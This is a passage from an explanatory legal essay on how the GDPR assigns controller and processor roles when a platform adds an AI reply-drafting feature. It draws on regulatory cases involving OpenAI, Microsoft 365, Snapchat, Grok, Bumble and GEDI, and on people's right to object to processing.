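| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Depends on the user's settings | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Not by default | Each user decides, then up to 30 days after deletion | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Not by default | The customer's administrators decide, then up to 30 days after deletion | No |
| API | Not by default | Up to 30 days in logs; the customer's settings decide for stored conversations | Yes |
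| API with zero data retention | Not by default | OpenAI does not keep it | No |

OpenAI can train on consumers' chats unless they change a setting, but it trains on business customers' data only if they opt in. Consumers can keep a chat for years, whereas OpenAI normally removes API logs after 30 days.

Whether a supplier may train on Ben's message can depend on whether Ana pressed the button in the app or opened a chatbot in another window. Ben has no say in this and no way of knowing which she did.

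### The court order that overrode the 30 days

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. On 13 May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that the order was meant to let the newspaper investigate its copyright claims. Willison (2025) points out in *5th June 2025* that the order also covered API outputs for paying customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

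If Ana had pressed her button in July 2025 on a platform that used OpenAI's ordinary API, OpenAI would have had to keep the draft beyond the usual 30 days. Even without Ben's original message, a draft wishing him luck with his treatment would reveal something about his health. OpenAI stored the retained data separately, allowed only a small legal and security team to access them, and did not change its training policy.

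OpenAI opposed the order, calling it an overreach. Its duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to continue keeping the logs of accounts linked to web domains that the news organisations had identified, wherever the requests came from.

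The order tests the promise to act only on instructions. The platform wanted a draft and had agreed to 30 days' retention. The logs then became evidence in a lawsuit against OpenAI that did not involve the platform or Ana. OpenAI did not want to keep them, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI freely decided the purpose. But it kept them to meet its own legal duty, and the platform had no influence over that.

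Under Article 28, an American court order does not entitle a processor to go beyond its instructions. If OpenAI had been only a processor of Ana's draft, it would have had to rely on the platform's legal ground, and the platform had no lawsuit to defend. As a controller, OpenAI could at least have invoked its own need to defend legal claims, which is one of the Article 9 exceptions for health data. The controller role therefore describes the facts better and gives OpenAI the better defence, although it contradicts the label in the contract.

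Article 48 restricts the effect of foreign judgments that require a company to transfer or disclose personal data, unless the judgments rest on an international agreement such as a legal assistance treaty. The New York court had ordered OpenAI to keep the data, which is not obviously a transfer or a disclosure, so it is debatable whether the article applied.

OpenAI's terms allowed longer retention when the law required it. A platform that presents the 30-day retention period as its own instruction has to accept that exception as part of the instruction, so a court can extend the period in a case that does not involve the platform. Zero data retention protected customers better than the processor label did, because OpenAI had no stored content to preserve. Enterprise customers were also protected, but only because the court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the preservation order did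 not cover them.

The exception for European requests may not have helped Ana either. It covers logs for "user requests originating from within" the listed countries. Ana might be in Dublin, but the request that reaches OpenAI comes from the platform's servers, which might be in Virginia. The October order does not define where such a request originates. If OpenAI went by the server's location, it would still have had to keep the draft about Ben's treatment.

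## What decided cases show about control over ready-made and embedded services

A company that adds an AI feature to its app usually picks a service that another company has already designed, and the four views disagree about how much it decides by doing so. The large suppliers think a platform that picks a model and accepts its terms has decided how personal data are handled. Advocates of joint control think the designer decided much of it beforehand. No court appears to have settled the point for a feature like Ana's, but regulators have ruled on ready-made office software, and several cases concern chatbots built into social platforms.

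The table sorts the cases by what the parties argued about. The supplier's role was in dispute only in the two Microsoft cases.

| Case | Who had to answer | What the dispute was about | Supplier's role | Outcome or latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 | The Commission | Whether its contract left Microsoft to decide what the data were for, and transfers abroad | Controller for its own purposes and wherever instructions were missing | Closed in July 2025 after the Commission changed the contract |
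| Microsoft 365 Education in Austria | A school, the education ministry and Microsoft | A pupil's right to see her data | Controller for its own purposes | Microsoft appealed in November 2025 |
| Snapchat's My AI in the UK | Snap | Whether Snap had assessed the risks before launch | Not decided | Closed in May 2024 without an order |
| Snapchat's My AI in Germany | Snap's London company | Whether Snap had a legal ground for using chats for advertising | Not decided | Judgment against Snap in September 2026 |
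| Training Grok on X posts, 2024 | X's Irish company | An urgent request to stop the training | Not decided | Ended when X gave a permanent undertaking |
| Training Grok on X posts, 2025 | X's Irish company | Whether the training was lawful | Not decided | Inquiry opened in April 2025, with no decision that year |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | X's Irish company, and in the UK also the model's maker | Whether the companies protected the people shown | Not decided | Inquiries opened in February 2026 |

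### The European Commission's contract with Microsoft

A separate regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), oversees the EU's own institutions under a 2018 regulation that defines controllers and processors much as the GDPR does. The EDPS (2020) examined the institutions' earlier licence agreement with Microsoft and discussed the company as a controller, starting with Microsoft's right to change the terms on its own. In May 2021, days after the Commission signed a new agreement, the EDPS opened another investigation because it had signs that several of its main concerns remained.

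In the decision that followed, the EDPS (2024) treated the Commission as the controller. The Commission had chosen Microsoft 365 for its own work, although it had not built the package. The Commission and Microsoft agreed that the Commission was the controller, but they disagreed with the EDPS about how precise the Commission's instructions to Microsoft had to be.

Microsoft argued that a customer cannot reasonably give a global cloud company detailed instructions on how to run its core business, and that a general understanding of the processing was enough. The EDPS partly agreed. Microsoft could decide the non-essential means and even draft the Commission's instructions, provided the Commission accepted them. But the customer had to decide the types of data and every purpose, and set them out in a document that bound Microsoft.

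The agreement failed that test in several places. For example, it let Microsoft use data for "making improvements to user productivity" without defining the phrase. The Commission told the EDPS what it took the phrase to mean, but that explanation did not bind Microsoft.

The Commission also believed that "troubleshooting" let Microsoft use Commission data only to fix services the Commission subscribed to, while a letter from Microsoft indicated that the word covered other online services as well. Microsoft maintained that meetings had further specified the instructions, but the agreement gave a complete list of the documents that counted, and neither side explained how the meetings had been documented.

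The EDPS concluded that the Commission had let Microsoft determine the purposes and means of processing, which made Microsoft a controller for that processing. It relied on the EU institutions' equivalent of GDPR Article 28(10), under which a processor that oversteps its instructions becomes a controller. The main problem was that the instructions left gaps that Microsoft could fill as it liked. The EDPS also found that Microsoft had been applying a contract amendment before the two sides signed it, and took this as a sign that Microsoft did not always regard its instructions as binding.

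Relying on a supplier's standard terms can be risky for a platform. OpenAI's terms, for example, let it keep abuse logs beyond 30 days to protect its services or other people. The EDPS pointed out that EU regulators already consider "IT-security purposes" too vague a description without further details. A platform that accepts OpenAI's wording without asking what it covers might therefore breach the rules on processor contracts, and OpenAI might become a controller for whatever it does under that wording.

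After the decision, suppliers can still argue that a customer adopts their terms as its own instructions by signing, but the terms must be precise enough to serve as instructions. The EDPS may have expected more of the Commission, which is responsible for the data of tens of thousands of people, than a regulator would expect of a start-up, but the GDPR's wording is almost the same as that of the rules the EDPS applied.

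### Work that Microsoft did for itself

The agreement also let Microsoft process data for its own "business operations". These originally covered six purposes, which an amendment in December 2023 cut to four: billing and account management, pay for staff and partners, internal reporting and business modelling, and financial reporting. Formally, Microsoft did all of this on the Commission's behalf, as its processor.

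The EDPS rejected that label. How Microsoft calculates commissions is a matter between Microsoft and its employees, and the Commission could not be responsible for it. Microsoft also chose which data to use. It had told the EDPS that it generally accepts a controller's responsibilities for this work, while leaving customers free to regard it as part of their instructions. The EDPS took this as evidence that the contract's label was a formality. It thought the Commission might share in the decisions only for basic billing and account management.

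Microsoft replied that it used only statistics for these purposes, such as the number of users who had sent at least one email in a month, and that the statistics were no longer personal data. The EDPS disagreed because Microsoft still had the look-up tables and keys that could link usage records to people. Microsoft's internal ban on re-identifying users did not change this, since the ban would be unnecessary if re-identification were technically impossible.

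By the same reasoning, an AI supplier that counts requests to forecast demand or pay its sales team could be a controller for that work. This would not help Ben much. Microsoft had agreed not to open customers' files for its business operations, so the finding was mostly about usage records, but the sensitive part of Ana's request is the text. The supplier's usage records might not identify her at all, because the requests come from the platform's account.

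Microsoft also argued that its own interest in some of the processing was irrelevant to its role. The EDPS disagreed, citing the mutual benefit in *Fashion ID*. But, like the EDPB, it accepted that being paid for a service does not make a company a controller. Charging for Ana's draft therefore does not by itself make an AI supplier a controller.

When EU or member state law obliges a processor to depart from its instructions, the EDPS considers it a controller for whatever it does to comply. This goes further than the wording of Article 28 requires. The article allows such departures, which might suggest that the company remains a processor. On the EDPS's view, if a European court ordered a supplier to preserve the draft about Ben's treatment, the supplier would be the controller of the preserved copy, as OpenAI probably was under the New York order.

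### What the Commission had to change

The EDPS can give orders to EU institutions but not to Microsoft. It heard Microsoft's arguments, but addressed its orders only to the Commission and left national regulators to judge whether Microsoft complied with the GDPR. It reprimanded the Commission and gave it until 9 December 2024 to comply with two orders (EDPS, *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law*, 2024).

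One order required the Commission to stop all data flows from its use of Microsoft 365 to Microsoft and its sub-processors in countries outside the European Economic Area that the EU does not recognise as protecting data adequately. The other required it to make the rest of the processing comply with data protection law. The Commission had to work out which data went to whom and why, and use its contract and other measures to ensure that Microsoft acted only on documented instructions, unless a sufficiently protective law required otherwise.

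The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*. The Commission meanwhile changed its arrangements, so the EDPS closed the case. Wiewiórowski (2025), writing as head of the EDPS in the letter *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365*, found the Commission "now in control of what happens in its use of Microsoft 365 services".

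He gave several reasons. The Commission had specified the types of data and the purposes, and had taken steps to keep them specified if Microsoft changed the services and to bring all its Microsoft 365 services under the stricter data protection terms. It had also limited transfers to the countries named in the contract. Microsoft had finished setting up its EU Data Boundary, which keeps most of the data in Europe. Wiewiórowski did not return to the question of Microsoft's role, but he concluded that Microsoft would process the data to provide the services, and would process them further only for compatible purposes in the public interest or where the law required it.

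The Commission kept using the same ready-made package. A customer can therefore control processing that another company designed, if it knows what the processing is for and can hold the supplier to those purposes. The Commission, which also negotiates the licence for other EU institutions, needed sixteen months after the decision to meet those conditions. A dating app with ten employees could not expect to rewrite Microsoft's terms. But it would have less to specify, because an AI model that drafts replies does one job, while an office package does hundreds.

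According to the EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection* (2025), the proceedings covered only certain provisions, and closing them did not confirm that the Commission complied with the rest. The Commission has offered the improved terms to other EU institutions that buy Microsoft 365 under the same agreement, but private companies would have to negotiate their own.

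### A pupil's request in Austria

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), decided a case in which the customer had much less influence. In 2023 the father of a pupil at a state secondary school asked what data Microsoft 365 Education held about his daughter, and received incomplete answers. In June 2024 noyb, a Vienna-based privacy organisation, complained on her behalf against the school, the regional education directorate, the education ministry and Microsoft Corporation, the American parent company.

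The ministry had negotiated a framework agreement with Microsoft's European subsidiary, and in 2018 the school's management had chosen Microsoft from several cloud providers. Neither had full information about which cookies the software placed on pupils' devices. At a hearing in January 2025, the ministry's officials could not explain what Microsoft meant by "business modelling", one of its purposes for using data. The authority got the impression that Microsoft had not disclosed everything during the contract negotiations.

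The authority nevertheless decided that the school and the ministry were joint controllers. The school had decided to use the software and the ministry had provided it. Austrian school law names the school's management as the controller for pupils' rights and the ministry as the controller for the IT systems it supplies. The authority did not accept that this division made each of them responsible for only some of the GDPR's duties. In its view, a controller is responsible for an operation as a whole, and the law had only divided tasks between the two, as joint controllers must do anyway. It dismissed the complaint against the education directorate, which had no influence on the contract or the use of the software.

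No law names Ana's platform as a controller, so part of this reasoning does not apply to it. The contrast between the school and the directorate is still useful. Both were public bodies in the same school system, but the authority held only the school responsible, partly because the school had made the choice.

The school and the ministry were responsible for sending the data to Microsoft even though they lacked access to some of it, and the authority ordered them to find out from Microsoft what it had received. Their responsibility ended when the data reached Microsoft. Microsoft was responsible for what it then did with the data for its own purposes, just as Facebook was responsible in *Fashion ID* for its later use of visitors' data.

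Ana's platform would have a weaker excuse than the school, because its own servers assemble and send the text, whereas Microsoft's software placed cookies on the pupil's device without the school's knowledge. If the supplier's software also collected other data, such as details about Ana's phone, the platform would be responsible for that transmission even if its engineers had never noticed it.

Microsoft Corporation argued that its Irish subsidiary was the processor for the school software and that it was only a sub-processor. The authority relied partly on a list of Microsoft's "legitimate business operations" in a document for Austrian schools, which included internal reporting, fighting fraud and improving energy efficiency. Microsoft dismissed the document as a marketing paper for customers, but it had conceded in its submission that it processed some data for its own business operations.

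The authority held Microsoft's parent company responsible for these uses. The parent had developed the product, continued to develop it in the United States and set the group's policies. The authority cited two Court of Justice judgments. One treated an advertising association as a controller because it set rules and technical specifications that other companies followed. The other concerned a Lithuanian health authority that had set parameters for an app built by another company. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary may have been a joint controller, but it was not a party to the case.

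The authority linked the parent's influence over the design to processing for Microsoft's own business. It left open that Microsoft might be a processor, or a sub-processor, when it only provided the software, so the decision does not establish that whoever designs a system controls what it does with data. An AI supplier that designs a model but has no purpose of its own for Ben's message would fall outside this reasoning.

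Logs that noyb saved while using the pupil's account contained the names of other companies, including OpenAI, and nobody explained why. The authority ordered Microsoft to state whether and to what extent it had passed the pupil's data to OpenAI, LinkedIn and the advertising technology company Xandr. It did not rule on OpenAI's role because it did not yet know whether OpenAI had received any data.

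Microsoft had four weeks to give the pupil full access to the data it had used for its own purposes, and to explain terms such as "business modelling" clearly enough for her to understand. The school and the ministry had ten weeks to provide their part, and an answer from either was enough. All three also had to check for data from technically unnecessary cookies and delete any they found. The pupil could therefore demand answers from both the customer and the supplier.

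noyb's *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*, a log of the case, records that Microsoft appealed on 11 November 2025, so the findings about roles may not last. In a second decision, dated 21 January 2026, the authority found that Microsoft had no legal ground for using such cookies on the pupil's devices, and noyb (2026) reported that the company had four weeks to stop. A Microsoft spokesperson told AFP that the company was reviewing that decision.

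### Snapchat's chatbot

Snapchat's My AI looks more like Ana's button, because a social platform offers it and OpenAI supplies the technology. Snap opened it to all its UK users in April 2023. In October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, a warning that it intends to act, after provisionally finding that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users, particularly children, before launching the chatbot. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had made an adequate assessment.

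The ICO closed the case in May 2024 without issuing an enforcement notice, after Snap had carried out a more thorough assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR requires controllers to assess high-risk processing in advance, so the ICO was treating Snap as a controller. It did not pursue OpenAI.

That silence does not mean that the ICO saw OpenAI as Snap's processor, since Snap would have needed an assessment even as a joint controller. The ICO opened its consultation on the roles of AI developers and their customers in August 2024, three months after it closed the Snap case, so the case does not show how it would apply the views in that consultation to My AI.

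The Cologne judgment of September 2026 leaves the same gap. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations sent Snap a warning letter in October 2023 and sued in March 2024. Rijo reports that the federation won on every point. Besides restricting the use of My AI chats for advertising, the court barred Snap from obtaining consent to personalised adverts through pre-ticked boxes and from preselecting alcohol and gambling as advertising topics in minors' accounts. Germany's federal data protection commissioner and the authority of North Rhine-Westphalia had both submitted written statements, and the judges adopted some of their reasoning.

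In the Snap case, the defendant was the company's London subsidiary, not its American parent. In Austria, noyb deliberately pursued Microsoft's parent company. The two cases show how much depends on whom the claimant chooses to pursue. The Cologne court had to decide whether the company before it had a legal ground for advertising, and it could do so without asking who else was involved.

Its order also applies only to the practice described in one pop-up, a screenshot of which is attached to the judgment. It does not stop Snap from running the chatbot or from sending users' messages to a model supplier to generate replies. The consumer organisation can already enforce the bans if it provides €20,000 as security in case a higher court overturns them.

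The result is still useful for Ana, because a platform that turns her thread into advertising data cannot shift responsibility to the company that made the model. It does not show who controls the drafting. Italy's warning to the newspaper publisher GEDI over its agreement with OpenAI, and the complaint against the dating app Bumble, were also directed at the company that held the content.

Regulators have practical reasons to pursue the platform rather than the supplier. The platform deals with the users, shows them the notices and holds the messages, so it is the easiest company to find and the one that can change the feature. A regulator that gets the feature changed may see no need to examine the supplier's contract. As a result, suppliers' claims to be processors have rarely been tested in AI cases.

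### X, Grok and common ownership

In the summer of 2024, X, formerly Twitter, was using Europeans' public posts to train its built-in chatbot, Grok, whose model is made by xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. In August, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the EU, asked the Irish High Court to stop this. X agreed to suspend its use of data from posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made that commitment permanent. That ended the case, so the court never decided whether X, xAI or both controlled the training.

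xAI bought X in March 2025. Two weeks later the commission opened an inquiry into X's Irish company over the use of European users' public posts to train generative AI models, including those behind Grok. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* lists it among three inquiries announced that year. None of the four large inquiries that the commission concluded in 2025 concerned X.

In February 2026 the commission opened another inquiry into X's Irish company, after people used Grok on X to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The ICO also began investigating the images that month, but it named both X's Irish company and the company that makes the model. The ICO's is the only chatbot case here in which a regulator has investigated the platform and the model's maker together.

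X and xAI have common ownership but are still separate entities under the GDPR, so one can be the other's processor, or they can be joint or separate controllers. X still needs a legal ground for giving users' posts to xAI. The GDPR's preamble accepts that a group may have a legitimate interest in sharing personal data for internal administration, but training a commercial model goes well beyond that.

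Because xAI owns X, it is harder to believe that X instructs xAI as a controller would instruct a processor. The Austrian authority faced a similar arrangement when Microsoft described its American parent company as a sub-processor of its Irish subsidiary. The authority decided by looking at which company directed the group. The same approach would probably make xAI a controller for training Grok, although a regulator would still have to establish who decided to use the posts and for what purpose.

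The platform's incentives also change when its owner makes the AI model. An independent messaging app has some reason to limit what its AI supplier keeps, because it could lose users over a leak and gains little from a better model that its rivals can buy too. An app whose owner makes the model benefits directly if the model learns from users' messages. If Ana's app belonged to its AI supplier, a contract limiting the supplier to the app's instructions would protect Ben less, because the same people could write the instructions and benefit from them.

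Ownership can also raise the maximum fine. The GDPR's 4% ceiling is based on the annual turnover of the whole economic unit to which a company belongs, and the group that owns X has included SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, since February 2026.

The Irish inquiry into training could produce the first decision on how a social platform and the maker of its built-in model share responsibility. The commission could also leave that question open, because it does not need to decide xAI's role to judge whether X had a legal ground for handing over the posts.

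## Objecting to the processing

The legal ground a company chooses for processing data determines whether its users can make the company stop. Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to processing that may have been lawful until then. An objection differs from a complaint to a regulator, which alleges that the company broke the law.

### How an objection works

The right to object covers processing based on legitimate interests or the public task, two of the six legal grounds in Article 6. Schools, councils and other public bodies use the public task ground for their official work. UK law has much the same right.

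Ben would have to give reasons relating to his "particular situation". He could write that he is having treatment, has told only one friend, and does not want a company he has never heard of to have that information. He would not have to prove that anything had gone wrong. The platform would then have to stop using his messages for drafts, unless it could show compelling grounds that override his interests, or needed the data for legal claims.

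This is a harder test than the one the platform faced at launch, when it weighed its interest against the interests of users in general and an ordinary business interest could be enough. Once Ben objects, the platform has to consider his own circumstances and carries the burden of proof.

While the platform considers his objection, Ben can ask it under Article 18 to restrict the processing, which means it may store his messages but do little else with them. If his objection succeeds, he can have the data deleted under Article 17. The platform must then tell everyone who received the data about the deletion, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and it must name those recipients if Ben asks. Processors count as recipients, so he could learn the AI supplier's name. The platform has a month to reply, which it can extend by two more if the request is complex.

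The rule for direct marketing is stricter. A person can object without giving reasons, and the company cannot refuse. It must stop the marketing and any profiling it does for that purpose. If the platform used Ana's thread to choose adverts for get-well gifts, it would have to stop as soon as she objected.

### The platform's choice of ground

| Legal ground | When it might cover the reply button | How a person can stop the processing |
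|---|---|---|
| Consent | Ana agrees to a clear request before her first draft | By withdrawing consent, which must be as easy as giving it |
| Contract | Drafting is part of the service Ana signed up for | By not using the feature or by ending the contract; Article 21 does not apply |
| Legal obligation | EU or national law orders a company to keep a copy | Article 21 does not apply |
| Public task | A state school uses the feature for its official work | By objecting |
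| Legitimate interests | The platform judges that the benefit outweighs the intrusion | By objecting |

The sixth ground, protecting someone's life, has no bearing on a reply button.

The controller chooses the ground and must name it in its privacy notice. A platform that wants to avoid objections therefore has a reason to choose contract. But that ground covers only what the contract with that particular person requires. In its 2023 judgment about Meta, the Court of Justice held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to something integral to the contract. A messaging app can deliver messages without drafting any, so contract is a poor fit for a free app. It is a better fit if Ana pays for a subscription whose main attraction is the drafts.

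The platform cannot rely on the contract ground to process Ben's messages. He may have his own contract with the app, but it does not include drafting Ana's replies. He has not consented either. That leaves legitimate interests, so Ben can object even if Ana, who pressed the button, cannot.

Regulators can also reject a company's choice of legal basis. In April 2023 Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali ordered OpenAI to stop relying on contract as its basis for training on ChatGPT users' data and to use consent or legitimate interests instead. The order, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), also required OpenAI to give people in Italy a tool for objecting, whether or not they used ChatGPT.

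Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions for health data, so sending Ben's sentence about his treatment to the supplier was unlawful from the start unless another exception applies. If so, Ben can demand its deletion without any weighing of interests. His right to object is more useful for the rest of what he wrote, such as the message about being away from Monday.

### Bumble's icebreakers

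A complaint against the dating company Bumble shows how a platform can leave people unsure which legal ground it is using. In December 2023 Bumble added AI Icebreakers to Bumble for Friends. Kroet (2025) reports that the feature runs on OpenAI's technology and writes an opening message from what people have put in their profiles. The person whose profile is used is in much the same position as Ben, because someone else wants the message.

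In June 2025 noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority about Bumble's AI icebreakers. According to noyb's *Bumble's AI icebreakers are mainly breaking EU law*, the app showed users a banner about the feature, and the banner came back every time they opened the app until they clicked "Okay". The banner looked like a request for consent, but noyb found that Bumble was relying on legitimate interests.

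The digital rights group EFF lists four allegations against Bumble. The first two are that it did not properly inform people about the processing and that its consent banner was fake. The third is that it had no valid ground under Article 6, because it never obtained consent and could not rely on legitimate interests. The fourth is that it also needed explicit consent for sensitive data, such as information about sexual orientation.

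If Bumble did rely on legitimate interests, Article 21 applied, and the company had to draw people's attention to their right to object, clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them. Someone who clicks "Okay" on a banner with no other button is likely to think they can no longer object. If Bumble relied on consent, a banner that keeps returning until the person agrees would hardly produce a free choice. A second button for refusing would have given Bumble a better defence.

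Bumble can argue that people write their profiles for strangers to read, and that an opening line about someone's love of hiking is a mild use of them. Ben wrote to one friend and could not have expected his words to be used in a similar way, so a legitimate-interests argument that succeeded for Bumble could still fail for Ana's platform. The Austrian authority does not appear to have published a decision, and the allegations remain untested.

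### What Ana can object to

Ana can stop the drafts by not pressing the button. She needs Article 21 for processing she doesn't see, such as a safety log or a test of a new model, and for when Ben presses the button and sends her messages to the supplier.

The controller will probably rely on legitimate interests to keep the abuse-monitoring log, so Ana can object. The controller then has a reasonable argument for refusing, because the people the monitoring is meant to catch would opt out if they could. That argument is strong for automatic checks made when a request is sent, but weaker for keeping a harmless thread for 30 days afterwards, especially as suppliers offer some customers zero data retention. A supplier that can do without the log for those customers will struggle to show that Ana's entry is essential, though it could reply that it vets them first and that Ana's platform never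 applied for zero retention.

If she pasted the thread into a free chatbot instead, she would deal with the supplier directly and could usually switch off training in the settings. In its December 2026 statement on AI agents, the Data Protection Commission reminded people of their right to opt out of training and encouraged users to learn how each service's opt-out works. That advice is less useful to Ben, who has no account with the supplier and no setting to change.

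### Where Ben's objection goes

If Ana were the only controller, Ben's objection would have no legal force, because the household exemption covers her. He could still ask her, as a friend, not to press the button.

If they are colleagues and their employer bought the software, Ben writes to the employer. A private firm would probably rely on legitimate interests for the feature, since an employment contract does not depend on AI drafts, and a public hospital might rely on its public task. Ben can object in both cases. The platform, as processor, has to help the employer comply, and must pass on the same duty in its contract with the AI supplier. But some products may let administrators switch the feature on or off only for the whole organisation. The employer would then have to choose between breaching Article 21 and switching the feature off for everyone, so it is better to ask how a product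 handles objections before buying it.

If the platform is the controller and the supplier its processor, Ben sends his objection to the platform. The platform would struggle to show compelling grounds for refusing, because Ana can answer a friend without a machine's help. Without such grounds, it would have to stop sending Ben's messages to the supplier in all his conversations, not just the one with Ana. Its software could leave out only his messages, but a draft based on Ana's side of the thread alone would be useless. Switching the button off in any thread that includes him is simpler. Ana would probably notice that the button was off, and might guess that Ben had objected.

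The supplier's role is to delete any data it still holds when the platform asks. If Ben writes to the supplier by mistake, it has no authority to decide on his objection, and a well-drafted contract will require it to forward the request promptly. The supplier must help the platform only "insofar as this is possible", which could be a problem if its systems delete logs by age and cannot remove a single entry.

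Under joint control, Ben can object to either the platform or the supplier, but the supplier sees requests from the platform's account and does not know which of them contain his words. Article 11 does not require a controller to collect more information merely to identify someone, although Ben may supply it himself. The platform could store the supplier's reference number with every draft, so that it can tell the supplier which requests to delete. If the Article 26 arrangement only named a contact address, the supplier would be unable to act.

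Each joint controller would also have to justify its own part of the processing. The supplier might have compelling reasons to keep a log of a request that its classifiers flagged, while the platform has none for making further drafts. Ben's objection would then succeed against the further drafts but not the log, and the reply should tell him so.

If the supplier is a separate controller for its logs or its training, Ben needs to object to both the platform and the supplier. The platform can stop sending his messages, but it cannot decide for the supplier what happens to those already sent. If the platform deletes his data, it must tell the supplier, but the supplier then decides on its own grounds what to do.

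### What can still be undone

A successful objection stops future processing. Its effect on data already processed depends on where copies remain. The table uses the retention periods of the large suppliers' business services.

| What remains | How long it normally lasts | What a successful objection can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The package in the model's working memory | Seconds | Nothing for that draft, but no further packages |
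| Encrypted intermediate results | Up to 24 hours | Usually nothing, because they expire first |
| The supplier's safety log | Up to 30 days, or longer in some cases | Deletion, unless the controller shows compelling grounds or needs the log for legal claims |
| A conversation stored for the platform's convenience | From 30 days to indefinitely | Deletion, which the platform can usually order itself |
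| The reply that Ana sent | As long as the thread | Very little, because it is now Ana's message |
| A model trained on the thread | As long as anyone uses the model | Exclusion from later training, and perhaps filters on what the model produces |

The timing works against Ben because the platform has a month to answer him and the ordinary log lasts 30 days. If the platform answers on the last permitted day, it could truthfully tell him that nothing is left to delete. The law requires an answer without undue delay, but a platform can be slow without obviously breaking that rule. Asking for restriction could backfire, because it freezes the data and might keep a log entry past its normal deletion date. Ben would do better to ask for deletion straight away.

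Objecting is hardest when the data are used for training, because a model does not store Ben's message as a record that someone can look up and remove, although it may sometimes reproduce text it was trained on. The developer can retrain the model without the message, which is expensive, or filter the output and leave the message out of the next version. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that objecting is largely theoretical once the data are in a trained model. That seems right for a model already in use, but much less so for data a company has collected and not yet used. For this reason, the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 suggests leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the outset.

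A regulator can act at that earlier stage. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Irish Data Protection Commission's September report on its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025, describes a voluntary process in which the regulator tries to influence a product's design before the company processes any data. The report's observations on AI cover the right to object, along with transparency, legal grounds, data minimisation, children and automated decisions. Supervision is separate from the regulator's formal inquiries, so Ben cannot count on a published decision to cite against his own platform.

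Talks of this kind led several companies to commit to the Irish regulator that they would not train on private messages. These commitments protect Ben better than a right to object to the same training, because they apply even if he never finds out that Ana uses an AI agent.

### GEDI's newspaper archive

The Garante intervened before a transfer in the case of GEDI, publisher of the Italian newspapers la Repubblica and La Stampa. Reuters' *Italian watchdog warns publisher GEDI against sharing data with OpenAI* reports that in September 2024 GEDI announced a partnership with OpenAI to bring its Italian-language content to ChatGPT users. Hersey (2024), in *OpenAI’s Italian plan in doubt as watchdog warns GEDI over content deal*, describes it as a deal giving OpenAI access to the archives of GEDI's publications to train its models.

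On 27 November 2024 the Garante decided to warn GEDI that sharing the archive could break the GDPR, and announced the warning two days later. DataGuidance, a legal information service, names five GEDI group companies that received it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim ruling in GPDP investigation*, the regulator considered GEDI's reliance on legitimate interests insufficient, its transparency inadequate and its mechanisms for protecting people's rights ineffective. MLex adds that the regulator found fault with GEDI's risk assessment.

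A warning is the mildest of a regulator's corrective powers. It concerns planned processing that would probably break the law, so it carries no fine and does not establish a breach. Hersey described the investigation as ongoing at the time, and the Garante does not appear to have published a final decision against GEDI since. In May 2026 the Garante also warned Myndoor over its plug-in for Slack and Teams, according to *Osservatorio 2 2026* (2026), an Italian legal journal's survey of recent decisions.

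A newspaper archive contains stories about many people who never dealt with the publisher or OpenAI. A man whose arrest was reported in a local paper in 1994 could object only if he knew about the deal, and the training might have finished by the time he found out. The Garante's criticism of GEDI's legal basis therefore helps him more than a better objection form would. If a company cannot rely on legitimate interests for sensitive data, it is not up to the people in the stories to act.

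The case helps Ben most if Ana's platform lets its supplier train on conversations. The platform would then be in GEDI's position, except that GEDI's newspapers had already published the contents of its archive, while Ben's message was private. If the supplier only writes drafts, the comparison is much weaker, because OpenAI wanted GEDI's archive for its own models.

### The proposed rule for AI

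In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR, which would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* lists these safeguards as data minimisation, protection against the disclosure of data that remain in a model, and an "unconditional right to object". Because the article covers operating AI, it would apply to Ana's button.

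An unconditional right to object would work like the existing rule for direct marketing. Ben could stop a company from using news of his illness without having to describe the illness to it, and the platform could not refuse on compelling grounds. This would be a problem for safety logs, because people who abuse a service could object too.

PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that the EDPB and the EDPS, in a joint opinion published in February 2026, thought the article unnecessary because companies can already rely on legitimate interests for AI. If lawmakers kept it, they wanted it to refer expressly to the usual three-step test, which requires a company to have a legitimate interest, need the processing to pursue it, and weigh that interest against people's rights. They also observed that the unconditional right to object goes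 beyond existing law. noyb's *Digital Omnibus* notes that the opinion did not strictly oppose relying on legitimate interests to train AI.

The campaign group EDRi was more critical, warning in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that people could read the article as a presumption that extensive reuse of data is lawful, which would make the right to object ineffective. This concern has some force even if the right to object is unconditional. An opt-out protects only people who know about the processing, and Ben is unlikely to know, whereas a duty to weigh his interests properly applies even if he never contacts the company.

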